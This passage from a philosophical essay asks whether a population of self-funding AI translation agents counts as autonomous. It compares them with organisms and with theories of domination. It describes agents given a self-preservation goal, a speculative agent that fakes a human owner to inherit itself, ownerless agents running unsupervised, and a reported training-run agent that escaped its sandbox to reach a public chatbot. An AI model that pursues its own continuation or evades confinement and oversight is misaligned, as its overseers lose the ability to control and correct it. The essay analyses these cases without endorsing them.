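A customer's power over the agents depends partly on how many customers there are. Suppose 360 customers each pay the agents USD 5 a day. The population could lose 60 of them and still break even, so no single customer could dictate how the agents work. Now suppose one customer pays USD 1,200 a day and the others pay USD 600 between them. If the large customer left and costs stayed the same, the reserve would last ten days. That customer could probably decide which jobs the agents took and what counted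 as a good translation. Beaulieu and Kriegman similarly argue that an employer has such precise control over the product of a worker's labour because the worker has to provide value to the employer to subsist.

The 100 agents are more like a firm than a self-employed person. If a self-employed person's business fails, she can look for a job, and she has needs and projects that never depended on the business. A firm's activity ends when it can't pay its bills. But a firm usually has people who can open accounts and sign contracts for it. Many websites keep programs out, so the agents might fail to find customers even if they did everything a competent translator would do.

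### What a wallet adds

Some companies that build payment tools for agents claim that a cryptocurrency wallet makes an agent autonomous, since the agent can then earn, spend and "survive" on its own. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) call this a misconception in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, arguing that it confuses two kinds of autonomy. *Intelligence autonomy* is the ability to act on perception, learning and experience instead of strictly following programmed rules. *Execution autonomy* is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown.

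A wallet provides neither of these, because it doesn't make a model more intelligent and administrators can still shut down the servers the agent runs on. Allen and colleagues conclude that a wallet gives an agent automation, because the agent can make payments without a person approving each one. Agents can also do this without cryptocurrency, by using ordinary financial services through software. They say it is more defensible to claim that some blockchain payment systems are neutral and hard to censor, so these systems don't treat an agent's payments differently from a person's.

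Their argument succeeds against the companies' claim, but the point about servers concerns who can stop the agents. It doesn't show that the agents fail to maintain themselves in the enactive sense. A wallet matters to that question because it may let the agents change more of the conditions they operate under. If their host raised its prices overnight, agents with a wallet could move to a cheaper host right away, while agents without one might have to wait for the operator to approve the payment. But if the operator fills the wallet every month and the agents never use it to change anything, they still depend on the operator for their upkeep.

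## Comparing supplied infrastructure with an organism's niche

Every organism depends on conditions it did not make. Cows need grass, and people need oxygen that plants release. If these needs don't stop a cow or a person from being autonomous, a defender of the 100 agents' autonomy can argue that needing servers and electricity shouldn't stop the agents either. This argument, the niche reply, treats whatever people supply as the agents' niche.

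The reply has support in the philosophy of biology. Alvaro Moreno objects that people have mostly understood biological autonomy as self-sufficiency, which puts it in tension with collective ways of living. He argues for a view of autonomy that is compatible with collaboration and with symbiosis, in which different species live closely together.

But although a cow gets its grass from outside, it grows its own stomach. If a farmer had to replace that stomach every few years, we would think of the cow quite differently. The agents get both kinds of thing from outside. Electricity and customers resemble food and habitat, whereas processors and model weights function more like a stomach or a brain. Organisms build and repair such parts themselves, and the agents don't. We can call this the body objection.

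A defender could answer that a program lives on a server as a fish lives in a pond, which would make the hardware a habitat. Both comparisons sound reasonable, so we need a way to tell body from niche that doesn't depend on which comparison we prefer.

### What a constraint is

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, distinguish the processes that run through an organism from the *constraints* that direct them. A process changes or uses up the things that take part in it, while a constraint affects how the process goes without being changed by it.

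More exactly, suppose a process turns A into B. Something else, C, is a constraint on that process over a time scale τ if it meets two conditions:

1. B comes about differently under the influence of C than it would without C.
2. The features of C that make this difference stay the same while the process runs.

In symbols,

$$A \xrightarrow{\;C\;} B \qquad (\tau)$$

Blood vessels are a constraint on the flow of oxygen. Without them, oxygen would only diffuse through the body. They carry it close to every cell, and their shape doesn't change as it flows. An enzyme is a constraint on the reaction it speeds up. It changes briefly while bound to a molecule, then returns to its original form. Over longer periods enzymes decay and blood vessels grow, so Montévil and Mossio call something a constraint only relative to a particular process and time scale.

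On this account, a constraint channels energy and matter without supplying either. Montévil and Mossio argue that this holds even for the heart, which seems to give the blood its energy. In their view, the energy comes from chemicals stored in the heart's muscle cells, and the heartbeat uses those chemicals up. The constraint is the heart's architecture, which turns that energy into a push in the right direction and is much the same after the beat as before.

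The definition separates the agents' supplies into parts of the process and constraints on it. When one of the 100 agents translates a page, the electricity turns into heat and the customer's order is finished, so both are part of the process. The processor directs the current through its circuits and can do so again a moment later. The model weights affect which word comes next, and running the model doesn't change them. The processor and the weights are therefore constraints on the translation.

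However, a constraint can lie outside the body. A sloping board constrains a ball that rolls down it, but the rolling does nothing to make or maintain the board. The fish's pond also constrains how the fish swims. To find out which constraints belong to a system, we have to ask what maintains them.

### Constraints that maintain one another

Constraints wear out, and something has to repair or replace them. Montévil and Mossio say that one constraint depends on another when the second directs a process that produces the features the first needs to do its job:

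$$A_1 \xrightarrow{\;C_1\;} B_1 \quad (\tau_1), \qquad\qquad A_2 \xrightarrow{\;C_2\;} C_1 \quad (\tau_2)$$

On the left, $C_1$ directs a process, and on the right it is the product of another process, which $C_2$ directs. If $C_1$ is an enzyme, $C_2$ could be the cell's ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins. A ribosome joins amino acids in the order given by a strand of messenger RNA, a working copy of a gene. The amino acids become part of the enzyme, but the ribosome and the RNA remain afterwards.

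A cell also can't make ribosomes without enzymes, so the dependence is mutual. Such mutual dependence gives rise to *closure of constraints*. A set of constraints is closed if each member depends directly on at least one other member, at least one other member depends on it, and the set can't be split into two closed sets. The last requirement, like the earlier one of strong connection, keeps separate organisms from counting as one system.

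This test resembles Di Paolo and Thompson's test for operational closure, except that the arrows connect constraints, the lasting things that direct processes, instead of the processes themselves. It is also harder to pass. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) says that candles, tornadoes and the water cycle all have closure of processes but not necessarily closure of constraints. The paper treats closure of constraints as a special case of closure of processes, because constraints are themselves slow processes.

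Enactivists can use the stricter test to answer Villalobos and Ward, who asked why a bacterium's closure should give it norms when a candle flame has none. *A Matter of Time* explains that a flame, unlike a bacterium, doesn't produce and repair the constraints that keep it organised. Mossio and Bich (2014) argue that a system with closure of constraints has norms because it must behave in a certain way or cease to exist. Villalobos and Ward would need a better comparison than the candle, though they could still ask why ceasing to exist should be *bad* for the system.

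Moreno and Mossio's *Biological Autonomy* (2015) describes an organism as open in its processes and closed in its constraints. Every organism needs a continuing supply of energy and matter from outside, so the niche reply is partly right, because the agents' need for electricity has no bearing on whether they are autonomous. Their autonomy depends on how many of their constraints they maintain.

### Who makes the processors

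Given sugar and a few mineral salts, the common gut bacterium *E. coli* can copy itself in about an hour, including its thousands of kinds of protein and the ribosomes that make them. The 100 agents could not make a transistor however much electricity they had. When a disk fails, a technician replaces it with one made in a factory.

The processors also don't depend on the agents. Montévil and Mossio observe that a computer's components don't disintegrate when someone takes it apart, whereas the parts of an organism depend on the whole. If the agents stopped working, their processors would work just as well for the next user.

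None of this depends on what the agents are made of. The tradition that *Biological Organization* describes treats the relations between parts as more important than the material, so silicon would be no obstacle if a silicon system produced its own parts. The book compares a thermostat, which switches off the heater when a room is warm, with an enzyme found in many cells, which starts a chain of reactions and shuts down when the chain's final product builds up. An engineer could draw the same diagram for both control loops, but only the cell makes the part that does the regulating.

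A defender might say that the agents contribute to their hardware by paying for it. Whether this is enough depends on what Montévil and Mossio mean by *direct* dependence. A constraint depends directly on another only if no later process helps produce the feature in question. Montévil and Mossio imagine a group in which some people hunt and others cook. Everyone needs the hunters, but the meat reaches the group only after the cooks prepare it, so the dependence on hunting is presumably indirect. They conclude that such a group is too loosely connected to count as a single closed system.

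Paying rent contributes much less directly to producing a processor than hunting does to providing an animal's dinner. The agents pay the host, the host orders equipment, and a factory turns silicon into chips using machines that the agents neither own nor maintain. Montévil and Mossio admit that they give no theoretical justification for requiring direct dependence, so a defender of the agents' autonomy can reject the requirement. That defender would then have to accept that a bakery's regular customer helps to maintain its oven, and through it her own breakfast, in the same sense that a cell maintains its enzymes.

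Mossio and Bich give another test, which doesn't require direct dependence. A river digs the bed that directs it, but it only appears to maintain its own constraints, because the water cycle would continue even if rivers never altered their beds. The same test gives a mixed result for the 100 agents and their giant host. The servers would run without the agents' rent, but the agents would lose access to them, so the agents maintain only their tenancy.

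### Notes that rewrite themselves

The agents come closest to closure of constraints in their own files. OpenLife's agents relied on notes they had written about themselves and on a store of memories. The notes are constraints because they guide the agent's work without being used up. If an agent's notes also guide what it stores in memory, and its memories guide how it rewrites its notes, then the notes and memories maintain each other.

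A defender could claim closure for the notes and memories alone and treat the hardware and weights as outside conditions. Montévil and Mossio allow a closed system to rely on outside constraints, so their account permits a claim of this form. The claim still faces the problem that files, unlike enzymes, don't run down without upkeep.

An investigator could apply the same test used for the river by making the 100 agents' notes read-only for three months and watching their income. If the agents earn as much as before, their editing resembles a river digging its bed. If they lose track of prices, quote for work they no longer do and run out of money, their activity depends on keeping the notes up to date, and the notes are a working part that the agents maintain.

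Agents could also help shape the weights, because those that run a downloaded model can train it further on records of their own work. The developer would still have done most of the shaping, but the later adjustments would depend on the agents.

### Organisms that outsource

The comparison so far has been with a free-living bacterium, which makes nearly all its own parts. Many organisms make fewer of their own parts, and some make far fewer. Organisms that outsource much of this work are more useful comparisons, because they show what an organism can stop making for itself and still be autonomous.

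A green plant uses light, water, carbon dioxide and minerals to make nearly all of its own parts, including the leaves and enzymes that capture the light. It has no substitute for the sun, but nobody thinks this makes it less autonomous. Lacking an alternative supplier therefore doesn't by itself show that something lacks autonomy.

*Buchnera* is a bacterium that lives inside special cells in aphids, the small insects that suck sap from plants. Sap contains too little of some amino acids, and *Buchnera* makes the missing ones. In return it gets food and shelter, and aphid mothers pass it on to their young. Its genome has shrunk to about 640,000 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA), roughly a seventh the size of *E. coli*'s. It has lost the genes for making phospholipids, the main material of cell membranes, and many of the genes that switch other genes on and off. *Buchnera* can't live outside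 the aphid.

*Buchnera* is a problem for a strict version of the body objection. It apparently relies on its host for the material of its own membrane, which is clearly part of its body, but it still copies its own DNA, assembles its own proteins and runs much of its own chemistry. If we count it as an organism, then an organism can depend on others for some of its body as well as its food.

The aphid needs *Buchnera* too, and without it grows poorly and has few or no offspring. Such partnerships are a problem for Montévil and Mossio's definition, which counts only the largest closed system in the available description as closed. If two organisms depend directly on each other, only the pair can count. Montévil and Mossio recognise that this would deny closure to a great many organisms, so they propose measuring a *tendency to closure* instead.

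To make the measurement, the investigator starts with a small volume inside one organism and gradually enlarges it, counting how many new dependencies between constraints it takes in at each step. The count rises quickly inside the first organism, peaks as the volume reaches that organism's edge, falls in the gap and rises again inside the second organism. Two peaks indicate two organisms, even though they can't live apart.

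This affects the case of the small host that would close without the agents' rent. If only the largest closed system counts, the defender can no longer answer that the agents' own circle of activities still exists inside the larger network. She can instead show that the agents form a peak of their own, which requires finding many dependencies among the things they maintain themselves. Counting dependencies by volume doesn't work for agents scattered across data centres, but the investigator could count them along the network.

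**A virus** depends on its host for more than *Buchnera* does. Outside a cell, it is an inactive particle of genetic material in a protein coat. It has no ribosomes, so it can make proteins only by entering a cell and using the cell's ribosomes. An agent's files on a disk are similarly inactive until somebody's machine runs them. Masumori and colleagues list "platform-level immune reactions" among the things OpenLife explores, a phrase that compares the platforms to a body and the agents to intruders.

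The virus uses the cell's equipment but specifies its own body, because its genes direct the cell's ribosomes to build a new coat. Nothing in the agents' files directs a factory to make the chips they run on. The agents have more control over where they run, however, because they can compare hosts, negotiate and move, while a virus particle drifts until it meets a cell it can enter.

**The domestic silkworm** has the opposite combination of strengths and weaknesses. After thousands of years of breeding, the moth can't fly and the caterpillars rely on people to bring them mulberry leaves. Without people, the species would die out. Maize also depends on people, because its husks hold the kernels too tightly for it to spread its own seed. But the silkworm still digests leaves, grows its organs and spins its cocoon without help. It needs people only to manage its niche, by feeding it, protecting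 it from danger and helping it find a mate.

A dairy herd depends on a farmer who can treat each cow differently. The farmer chooses the feed, arranges the breeding and can send one cow to slaughter while keeping the next. The farmer also measures success in litres of milk, a standard that isn't the cow's own. But the cow still heals her own cuts and makes her own blood, so people control much of what she does without maintaining her body for her.

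| Dependent | What comes from outside | Does it build its own working parts? | Is the provider an agent? | Can the provider cut off just this one? | Can the dependent switch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green plant | Light, water, carbon dioxide, minerals | Yes | No | No | Not from sunlight |
| *Buchnera* | Food, shelter, membrane material | Most of them | Yes, the aphid | To some extent, at a cost to the aphid | No |
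| Virus | Energy, raw materials, ribosomes | No, but it specifies them | Yes, if the host is a free-living cell | Often; many cells can destroy viral genes | Only by reaching another cell |
| Domestic silkworm | Leaves, protection, help with mating | Yes | Yes, people | Yes | No |
| Dairy cow | Feed, shelter, medical care, choice of mate | Yes | Yes, the farmer | Yes | Hardly ever |
| The 100 agents | Electricity, customers, hardware, weights, repair | Notes and some code | Yes, people | Yes | Sometimes, between hosts and models |

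The last three columns don't distinguish the agents from organisms. Silkworms and cows also depend on people who can stop providing for them, and they have less chance of finding another supplier than the agents do. Someone who argues that the agents can't be autonomous because people could abandon them has to say the same of silkworms, at least if "autonomous" has its enactive meaning.

The column about working parts does separate the organisms from the agents. Even *Buchnera*, which has lost most of the genes a free-living bacterium needs, makes far more of itself than the agents do. The body objection is therefore separate from the one about withdrawal. A guarantee that the host would supply servers forever would answer the objection about withdrawal, but it would bring the agents no closer to making a processor.

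### Whether the agents build their niche

Biologists speak of *niche construction* when organisms change their environment in a way that alters natural selection on themselves or their descendants. Beavers, the usual example, fell trees and dam streams, and their young grow up in the resulting ponds. Beavers that swim well do better there than they would beside a shallow stream.

Paying for a server doesn't automatically count as niche construction. An agent that rents a machine for a month and then leaves has used part of its niche, as a cow uses a field, but may have changed nothing for later agents. If 100 agents provide 0.01% of a large host's revenue, their payments won't affect what the host builds.

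On a larger scale, agents might construct their own niche. Suppose thousands of agents prefer hosts that accept payment from a wallet and don't ask for a human's identity. Hosts start to offer this because it brings in money, and agents that can manage a wallet then survive more often than agents that can't. The agents' spending would have changed the conditions that determine which of them survive, which could fairly be called niche construction. Conway Cloud already offers such a service, but its founder built it in the hope of attracting agents, so it is better evidence that people construct niches for agents than that agents construct their own.

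OpenLife's agents asked the researchers to build things, and the researchers did. This can count as the agents changing their surroundings, even though they did none of the building, because animals also change their surroundings by getting others to act. The greater honeyguide, an African bird, calls to people and leads them to wild bees' nests that it couldn't open itself. The people smoke out the bees and chop the nest open, and the bird eats the wax they leave.

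A request for a tool can work the same way. It counts as niche construction only if the tool exists because of the request and lasts long enough to change which ways of working succeed. If a researcher would have built the tool anyway, the agent merely predicted it. If she builds whatever the agents ask for because she finds the experiment interesting, requests will work only on people who share that interest. The honeyguide's relationship with people is more robust because they follow the bird to get honey.

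Niche construction supports the claim that the agents adjust how they interact with their surroundings. It doesn't answer the body objection, because changing a niche is different from producing the body that does the changing. Beavers build dams with bodies they grew themselves, while agents that improved their niche would do so with processors that somebody else made.

However, parts of an organism's niche can become part of the organism itself. Etxeberria and colleagues describe work by Isaac Hernández and Davide Vecchi on organisms that capture ingredients of their environment and integrate them into their own organisation. They also summarise Guglielmo Militello's work on mitochondria and other parts of complex cells that descend from separate organisms. Militello argues that the cell strictly controls how these parts move but does not necessarily deprive them of all their agency.

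If the agents on a server ran robots that tested its disks and replaced failing ones, whether the storage kept working would depend directly on constraints the agents controlled. The disks would still come from a factory, but the agents would be repairing their own equipment, which is part of what organisms do for their bodies.

### Ownerless agents and feral animals

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) compares AI agents that have lost their owners with feral animals, which descend from domesticated ones but live outside human control. The paper is a work of speculative design, which uses invented objects to explore a possible future. Here the object is a technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. Hu and Fangting developed the standard through a contest in which one side wrote rules and the other looked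 for ways around them, with language models helping to play both sides. In the last round, an agent creates a fake human owner and inherits itself.

The opening scenario is more ordinary. An owner sets up an agent that trades, pays for its own computing and sends her the profits. Its blockchain wallet still works after she dies, so it keeps trading, but nobody checks or corrects what it does. Over time, markets and software changes favour whatever behaviour brings in enough money to keep the agent running, and the owner's original purpose explains less and less of what it does.

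Hu and Fangting draw two lessons from biology. Feral populations change in new directions under new pressures rather than turning back into their wild ancestors. Feral populations also do harm because their abilities still work. Free-ranging cats, for example, are good hunters, and Hu and Fangting cite an estimate that they kill between 1.3 and 4 billion birds a year in the United States. An ownerless agent could likewise cause damage by being good at trading, with no owner to answer for it.

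Comparing ownerless agents to feral cats is a good warning about accountability, but it fails as an argument that the agents would be independent of people. A feral cat can live without an owner because it catches birds, turns them into muscle and gives birth to kittens, all without a machine that somebody else maintains. An ownerless agent still needs all its other suppliers. Hu and Fangting concede that it persists only while someone keeps the chain running.

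A closer comparison is a racehorse whose owner has died but whose stable fees still come out of the owner's bank account. Grooms still bring hay and a vet still visits. The horse has no owner, and nobody may be watching it, but we wouldn't call it feral. Even this comparison overstates the agent's independence, because a horse grows its own body, while the agent runs on hardware that people make.

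A cat that has starved to death cannot be revived, but Hu and Fangting point out that anyone could restart a bankrupt agent decades later by adding money to its wallet. In that respect the agent resembles a virus particle, which is inactive until it enters a cell. Agents also resemble viruses in how they reproduce. An agent can create successors, as agents in the Spore.fun experiment do, but each successor needs computing capacity that people have already built.

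Hu and Fangting go further and claim that every domesticated species has produced feral populations. The domestic silkworm seems to be a counterexample, since biologists know of no population that lives without human care. A species can go feral only if it has kept the abilities it would need to live on its own. Cats and pigs kept nearly all of these abilities. The silkworm still has its body but can no longer look after itself, whereas the agents never had a body of that kind.

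### How much of a body is enough

Autonomy can't require a system to make every part of itself, because many clearly autonomous systems don't. Someone with a pacemaker relies on a device that she didn't build and can't repair, and a surgeon has to replace it every decade or so. Hermit crabs protect their soft abdomens with shells that snails made. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but humans have lost an enzyme needed to make it and have to get it from food.

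The body objection must therefore allow for degrees, as Montévil and Mossio's measure does. They suggest that a free-living complex cell would score higher than a cell in an animal's body, and a single bacterium higher than a biofilm, a layer of bacteria living together on a surface.

Counting parts would be a poor way to measure the agents' autonomy. Suppose an investigator lists ten lasting things on which the translation work relies: processors, memory chips, disks, network equipment, cooling, the operating system, model weights, the agents' code, their notes and their customer records. The agents maintain the last three, or 30%. But if she listed the notes of each of the 100 agents separately, they would maintain 102 of 109 items, or 94%, although nothing about the agents had changed.

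Counting dependencies is better because it reflects how the items are connected. A cell's membrane counts heavily in Montévil and Mossio's measure because so many other parts depend on it. All 100 sets of notes depend on the disks and processors, which don't depend on the notes. Splitting the notes into more items adds more dependencies on the hardware but none in the other direction. Only the dependencies among the notes, code and records could belong to a closed set, and there are few of these compared with the thousands in a bacterium.

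Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, criticises closure of constraints for focusing too narrowly on self-production, and the emphasis on manufacturing here could be criticised in the same way. He proposes that living systems have purposes because they can control their internal dynamics and behaviour so as to maintain themselves. This is more favourable to the agents, which could control their spending, when they run and what work they choose even if they never make a chip. But Bich treats control as an addition to self-production, describing systems that "not just" produce and replace their parts but also control what they do. Good control would therefore strengthen the agents' claim to autonomy, but it wouldn't make up for their not producing their own hardware.

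The physical parts remain the hardest problem for a defender. The pacemaker patient outsources one part and makes nearly everything else, including the heart that the pacemaker regulates, whereas the agents outsource every physical part. An objector can accept that having a body is a matter of degree and still maintain that the agents contribute nothing physical. Robots that repaired the disks would give the agents some physical contribution, and further training of the weights would give them a larger share of their software. Masumori and colleagues, whose agents had neither, do not claim that OpenLife has achieved full autonomy.

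A narrower version of the niche reply still holds. The agents' need for electricity, customers and somewhere to run doesn't count against their autonomy, because every organism needs energy, materials and a habitat. But their reliance on other people's processors and weights is still a problem for the claim that the agents, as working machines, produce and maintain themselves.

A defender can still use the earlier reply to Jonas and claim autonomy for the business instead of the machines. The hardware would then be habitat, and the business's working parts would be its notes, code, customer records and ways of dealing with clients. This position is consistent, but it depends on whether those parts maintain one another and would deteriorate if the agents stopped tending them. A reasonable first test would be to freeze the notes for three months.

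## Weighing the power to withdraw support at will

Suppose the 100 agents had overcome every difficulty discussed so far. They pay for all their own repairs, their business would fail without their work, and the host has served them without interruption for ten years. The host's manager could still shut them down today. *Revocability*, a supplier's ability to withdraw a supply, is at its strongest here, because he needs no reason and the lost rent would hardly matter to a host this large.

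This complaint is about what the manager could do, so ten more years of good service wouldn't answer it. But anyone who makes it has to explain why a manager should be treated differently from a flood, which could stop the agents just as suddenly.

### Rousseau on depending on people

Jean-Jacques Rousseau gave the best-known reason in *Emile* (1762), his book on raising children. He distinguished dependence on things, which comes from nature, from dependence on people, which comes from society. He thought that depending on things does not harm freedom, because things have no will. A farmer who depends on rain, for example, cannot get more of it through flattery. But he thought that depending on people corrupts both parties, because the weaker has a reason to flatter and deceive, and the stronger develops a taste for being obeyed.

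Rousseau planned Emile's lessons so that the boy would learn from consequences instead of orders. If Emile breaks his bedroom window, the tutor leaves it broken, and the boy learns from being cold.

By this standard, the agents' need for electricity is harmless, but their need for a host who could refuse to sell it to them is not. Rousseau thought that if laws were as inflexible as the laws of nature, depending on people would be like depending on things. A contract that no manager could break would do this for the agents. They would still need the host, but they would no longer depend on the manager's moods.

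Emile can hardly tell which kind of dependence he lives under, because his tutor decides which windows stay broken. Rousseau remarks that no subjection is so complete as one that keeps the appearance of freedom. An operator who treats a zero balance as death is in much the same position as the tutor. To the agents, this rule looks like a fact about their world, but the operator can repeal it, as OpenLife's researchers did when they introduced the allowance. An investigator therefore has to ask who could change the arrangement.

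### Pettit's kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit turned this worry into a theory of freedom. In *Republicanism* (1997), he says that one party dominates another if it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the powerful party to take the other's interests into account. The power to interfere is enough for domination, even if it is never used. For Pettit, a slave whose kindly master never interferes with her is still unfree, because she acts only with his permission and nothing would stop him from interfering if he changed his mind.

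Pettit also thinks that people can interfere without dominating. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he imagines someone who wants to drink less and gives a friend the key to the drinks cupboard, asking the friend to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If the friend refuses to hand over the key tonight, the friend is interfering, but on terms the drinker set.

Some changes to OpenLife's agents were a little like this. The researchers added tools and background programs during the run, often because the agents had asked for them. Masumori and colleagues also describe a seventh agent, kei, whose job is to change the code under human supervision. Unlike the drinker, who can call off his arrangement, OpenLife's agents could not stop the researchers from making changes that no agent had requested.

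On Pettit's account, the host dominates the 100 agents if they can make choices at all. If the population has hundreds of small customers, they could ruin it by leaving together, but Pettit holds that only a person or a group that acts as one can dominate, and scattered strangers don't decide anything together. Thomas Simpson objects in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that people can always organise, so everybody lives under a power that could turn on them. If he is right, no human being meets Pettit's standard of freedom either, and it would be odd to hold the agents to it.

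### Whether unlikely interference matters

Ian Carter, in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), and Matthew Kramer, in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), hold that how free someone is depends on what others will probably prevent her from doing. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who is strong and clever enough to rule his neighbours but dislikes the idea and lives alone in the hills. Kramer holds that the neighbours have lost no freedom.

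Carter and Kramer can still deny that slaves with kindly masters are free. Such a slave usually has to keep her master in a good mood. She can go for a walk, and she can refuse to flatter him, but if she refuses, he will probably forbid the walk. She has therefore lost the option of doing both, and Carter and Kramer count combinations of actions when they measure freedom.

Pettit answers that if a low probability of interference were enough for freedom, a slave could free herself by flattering her master until he was sure to leave her alone, and servility surely can't make someone free. Carter and Kramer can reply that having to flatter him is itself a loss of freedom. The two sides then agree about nearly every real master and disagree mainly about the giant.

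Two hypothetical hosts illustrate the disagreement. The first is friendly and can cut the agents off at will, but there is only a 1% chance each year that it does. The second has signed an unbreakable contract, but its data centre is on a flood plain, and there is a 10% chance each year that a flood ends the service. Over five years, the agents have about a 5% chance of losing the first host and a 41% chance of losing the second. Agents that mainly want to keep running should choose the first. Pettit could agree that the first host is safer and still say that it dominates them.

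### Slaves and herds

None of this bears on whether a system produces and maintains itself. The objection from dependence needs its fourth premise, that nothing is autonomous if it persists only as long as someone else allows it. A slave is a counterexample, in the enactive sense of autonomy. Her master may be able to sell, starve or kill her, but her body still heals its own wounds and regulates its own temperature. She also has purposes of her own that often conflict with his, which is why slaveholders employed overseers and patrols.

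The same is true of farmed animals. A farmer's power to send a whole herd to slaughter tomorrow doesn't stop any cow in it from maintaining herself today. We may doubt that the herd is a single autonomous unit, but not because the farmer has power over it.

A change of legal status shows more exactly that enactive autonomy is compatible with being in someone else's power. Suppose a slave's master dies at midnight and his will frees her while she is asleep. Her legal status changes completely, but her body keeps doing what it did before and depends on the same things. If her enactive autonomy had been incompatible with the master's power, she would have become a self-maintaining organism at midnight, which is absurd. Likewise, if the agents' host signed an unbreakable contract tonight to keep supporting them, they would be more secure tomorrow but no better at maintaining themselves.

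So the mere fact that support can be withdrawn at will removes freedom of status but doesn't change enactive autonomy. The comparison supports only this inference. It doesn't show that the agents are autonomous or suggest that a program suffers a wrong anything like a slave's.

Living under somebody's power can change what a person wants. A slave, for example, may learn to want only what is safe to want, which is a real loss of self-direction. But this loss comes from the power's effect on what she wants, so a power that had no such effect would not cause it.

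### What an operator can do that a master can't

The critic's stronger reply is that an operator can stop an agent for a week and restart it, copy it, restore it to an earlier state or delete its wish to escape. A master can punish, sell or kill a slave, but he can't do any of these things. The operator's powers act on the agent's organisation, which is what enactive autonomy is about.

Pausing weakens the claim of autonomy less than we might expect. Clinics freeze human embryos for years and then thaw them, and many develop normally, so a living thing that somebody can halt may still be able to maintain itself. Agents like OpenLife's also stop and start all day, because the model does nothing between wakings, although some background programs keep running. An operator's pause differs from these routine gaps because the operator decides how long it lasts.

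**Copying** raises a question about individuality. If the operator started a second set of the 100 agents from the same files, both sets might be able to keep themselves going, as both halves of a dividing bacterium do. But they would have to share one wallet and one list of customers, or compete for them. Copying may matter more for the operator's incentives, because an operator with a spare copy loses little by deleting the original.

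**Restoring** an agent means returning it to an earlier saved state. Suppose the operator saves all 100 agents every night and, whenever they make a ruinous decision, restores the previous night's version and refunds the money. Their mistakes then have no lasting consequences, because he keeps them within survivable limits. If he would always do this, the agents are less precarious even before the first rescue, since outside help would keep them going whatever they did. If he could do it but never would, they are as precarious as they would be if he couldn't. Precariousness therefore depends on what the powerful party would do, which is closer to the question Carter and Kramer ask, whereas domination, for Pettit, depends on what that party could do.

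**Rewriting** is the most serious of these powers because it can change what the agents try to do and what counts as success for them. When OpenLife's researchers removed the ban on self-preservation, they also changed the labels in the transcripts the agents read from "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other", and merged each agent's separate conversations into one continuous record. The agents' spontaneous activity then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues think it plausible that the new instructions, along with other changes, caused much of the rise. If so, a few edits by people may have increased the agents' initiative more than the preceding month of experience did.

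The critic has a strong case against any population whose operator regularly rewrites it. The case is harder when an operator could rewrite the agents but never does. The argument about the slave at midnight applies here too, since an unused power doesn't change how the agents are organised. A surgeon could perhaps alter a patient's wishes by damaging part of her brain, but her wishes remain her own as long as nobody does it. But rewriting a person is rare and crude, while an operator can rewrite an agent in minutes and leave nothing that the agent would notice. An investigator should therefore ask for the records of every change before believing that an operator has never used the power.

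Companies that sell inference can also change agents without intending to. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), a list compiled in November, says that Google planned to redirect requests for two older Gemini models to newer ones from 1 December. Software that used the old models would keep working, but its answers and costs would change. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model behind sami and uro, was one of several models that its maker might retire as early as that winter. Nyx is safer because it runs on a downloaded model. Capacity is usually the reason for these decisions. OpenAI said that retiring GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December would free up computing power for newer models, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026).

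### Whether a revived agent was ever precarious

Hu and Fangting point out that anyone can revive a bankrupt agent by adding money to its wallet. If so, the agent perhaps never had anything at stake.

The collective's files were never precarious, but its activity was, since it stopped when the money ran out. Being able to restart the activity doesn't mean it was secure, just as restarting a patient's heart doesn't mean she was never in danger. The patient's case is more urgent because her brain begins to suffer within minutes.

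It also matters who pays and whether they had promised to. If a sponsor has promised to refill the wallet whenever it empties, the agent's income isn't what keeps it running. If nobody has promised anything and a stranger happens to pay thirty years later, that gift doesn't change the fact that the agent's activity had depended on its income.

The payment may not save the business, either, even if it restarts the software. Suppose the 100 agents stop for three months and a well-wisher then gives them a full reserve of USD 9,000. If half their customers have left by then, they take in USD 900 a day and spend USD 1,500, so they stop again after 15 days.

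### Five questions about a power of withdrawal

Even if revocability doesn't settle whether the agents are autonomous, it affects how secure and how free they are, and some powers of withdrawal are much more worrying than others. Five questions help to compare them:

1. Who holds the power?
2. What would using it cost the holder?
3. How selectively can the holder use it?
4. How much notice does the other party get?
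5. Are there substitutes that the other party could actually use?

A provider's leverage over one customer depends on whether it can cut off that customer alone. A host can threaten a single customer if it can suspend individual accounts. A power company that can only black out a whole district can't make demands of one tenant, because it would have to cut off everyone else to carry out its threat.

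Two decisions by OpenAI in 2026 show how differently such powers can work. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got round restrictions meant to confine it to a stored copy of the web, and reached a public chatbot. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested the system further. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed training and "internal inference" on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The word "internal" suggests that the pause affected OpenAI's own use of the models, so agents that bought inference as ordinary customers probably kept running.

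The other decision concerned Cursor, a programming tool that SpaceX had just bought. On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, and it proposed 12 November as the final day. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that OpenAI could not be confident SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after Cursor changed hands, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for.

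OpenAI never carried out the plan in full. It first extended Cursor's access beyond the November deadline, then announced a new agreement on 2 December that kept its models available in the tool, by then called Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) adds that the agreement also covers the newer Astra models, which OpenAI had said it would withhold, and strengthens the rules on how customers may use the models and their outputs.

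| Question | The September pause | The plan to cut off Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the power? | OpenAI, over its own systems | OpenAI, under a contract with a limited period for cancelling |
| What did it cost the holder? | Lost time against competitors | A customer, and the goodwill of some programmers |
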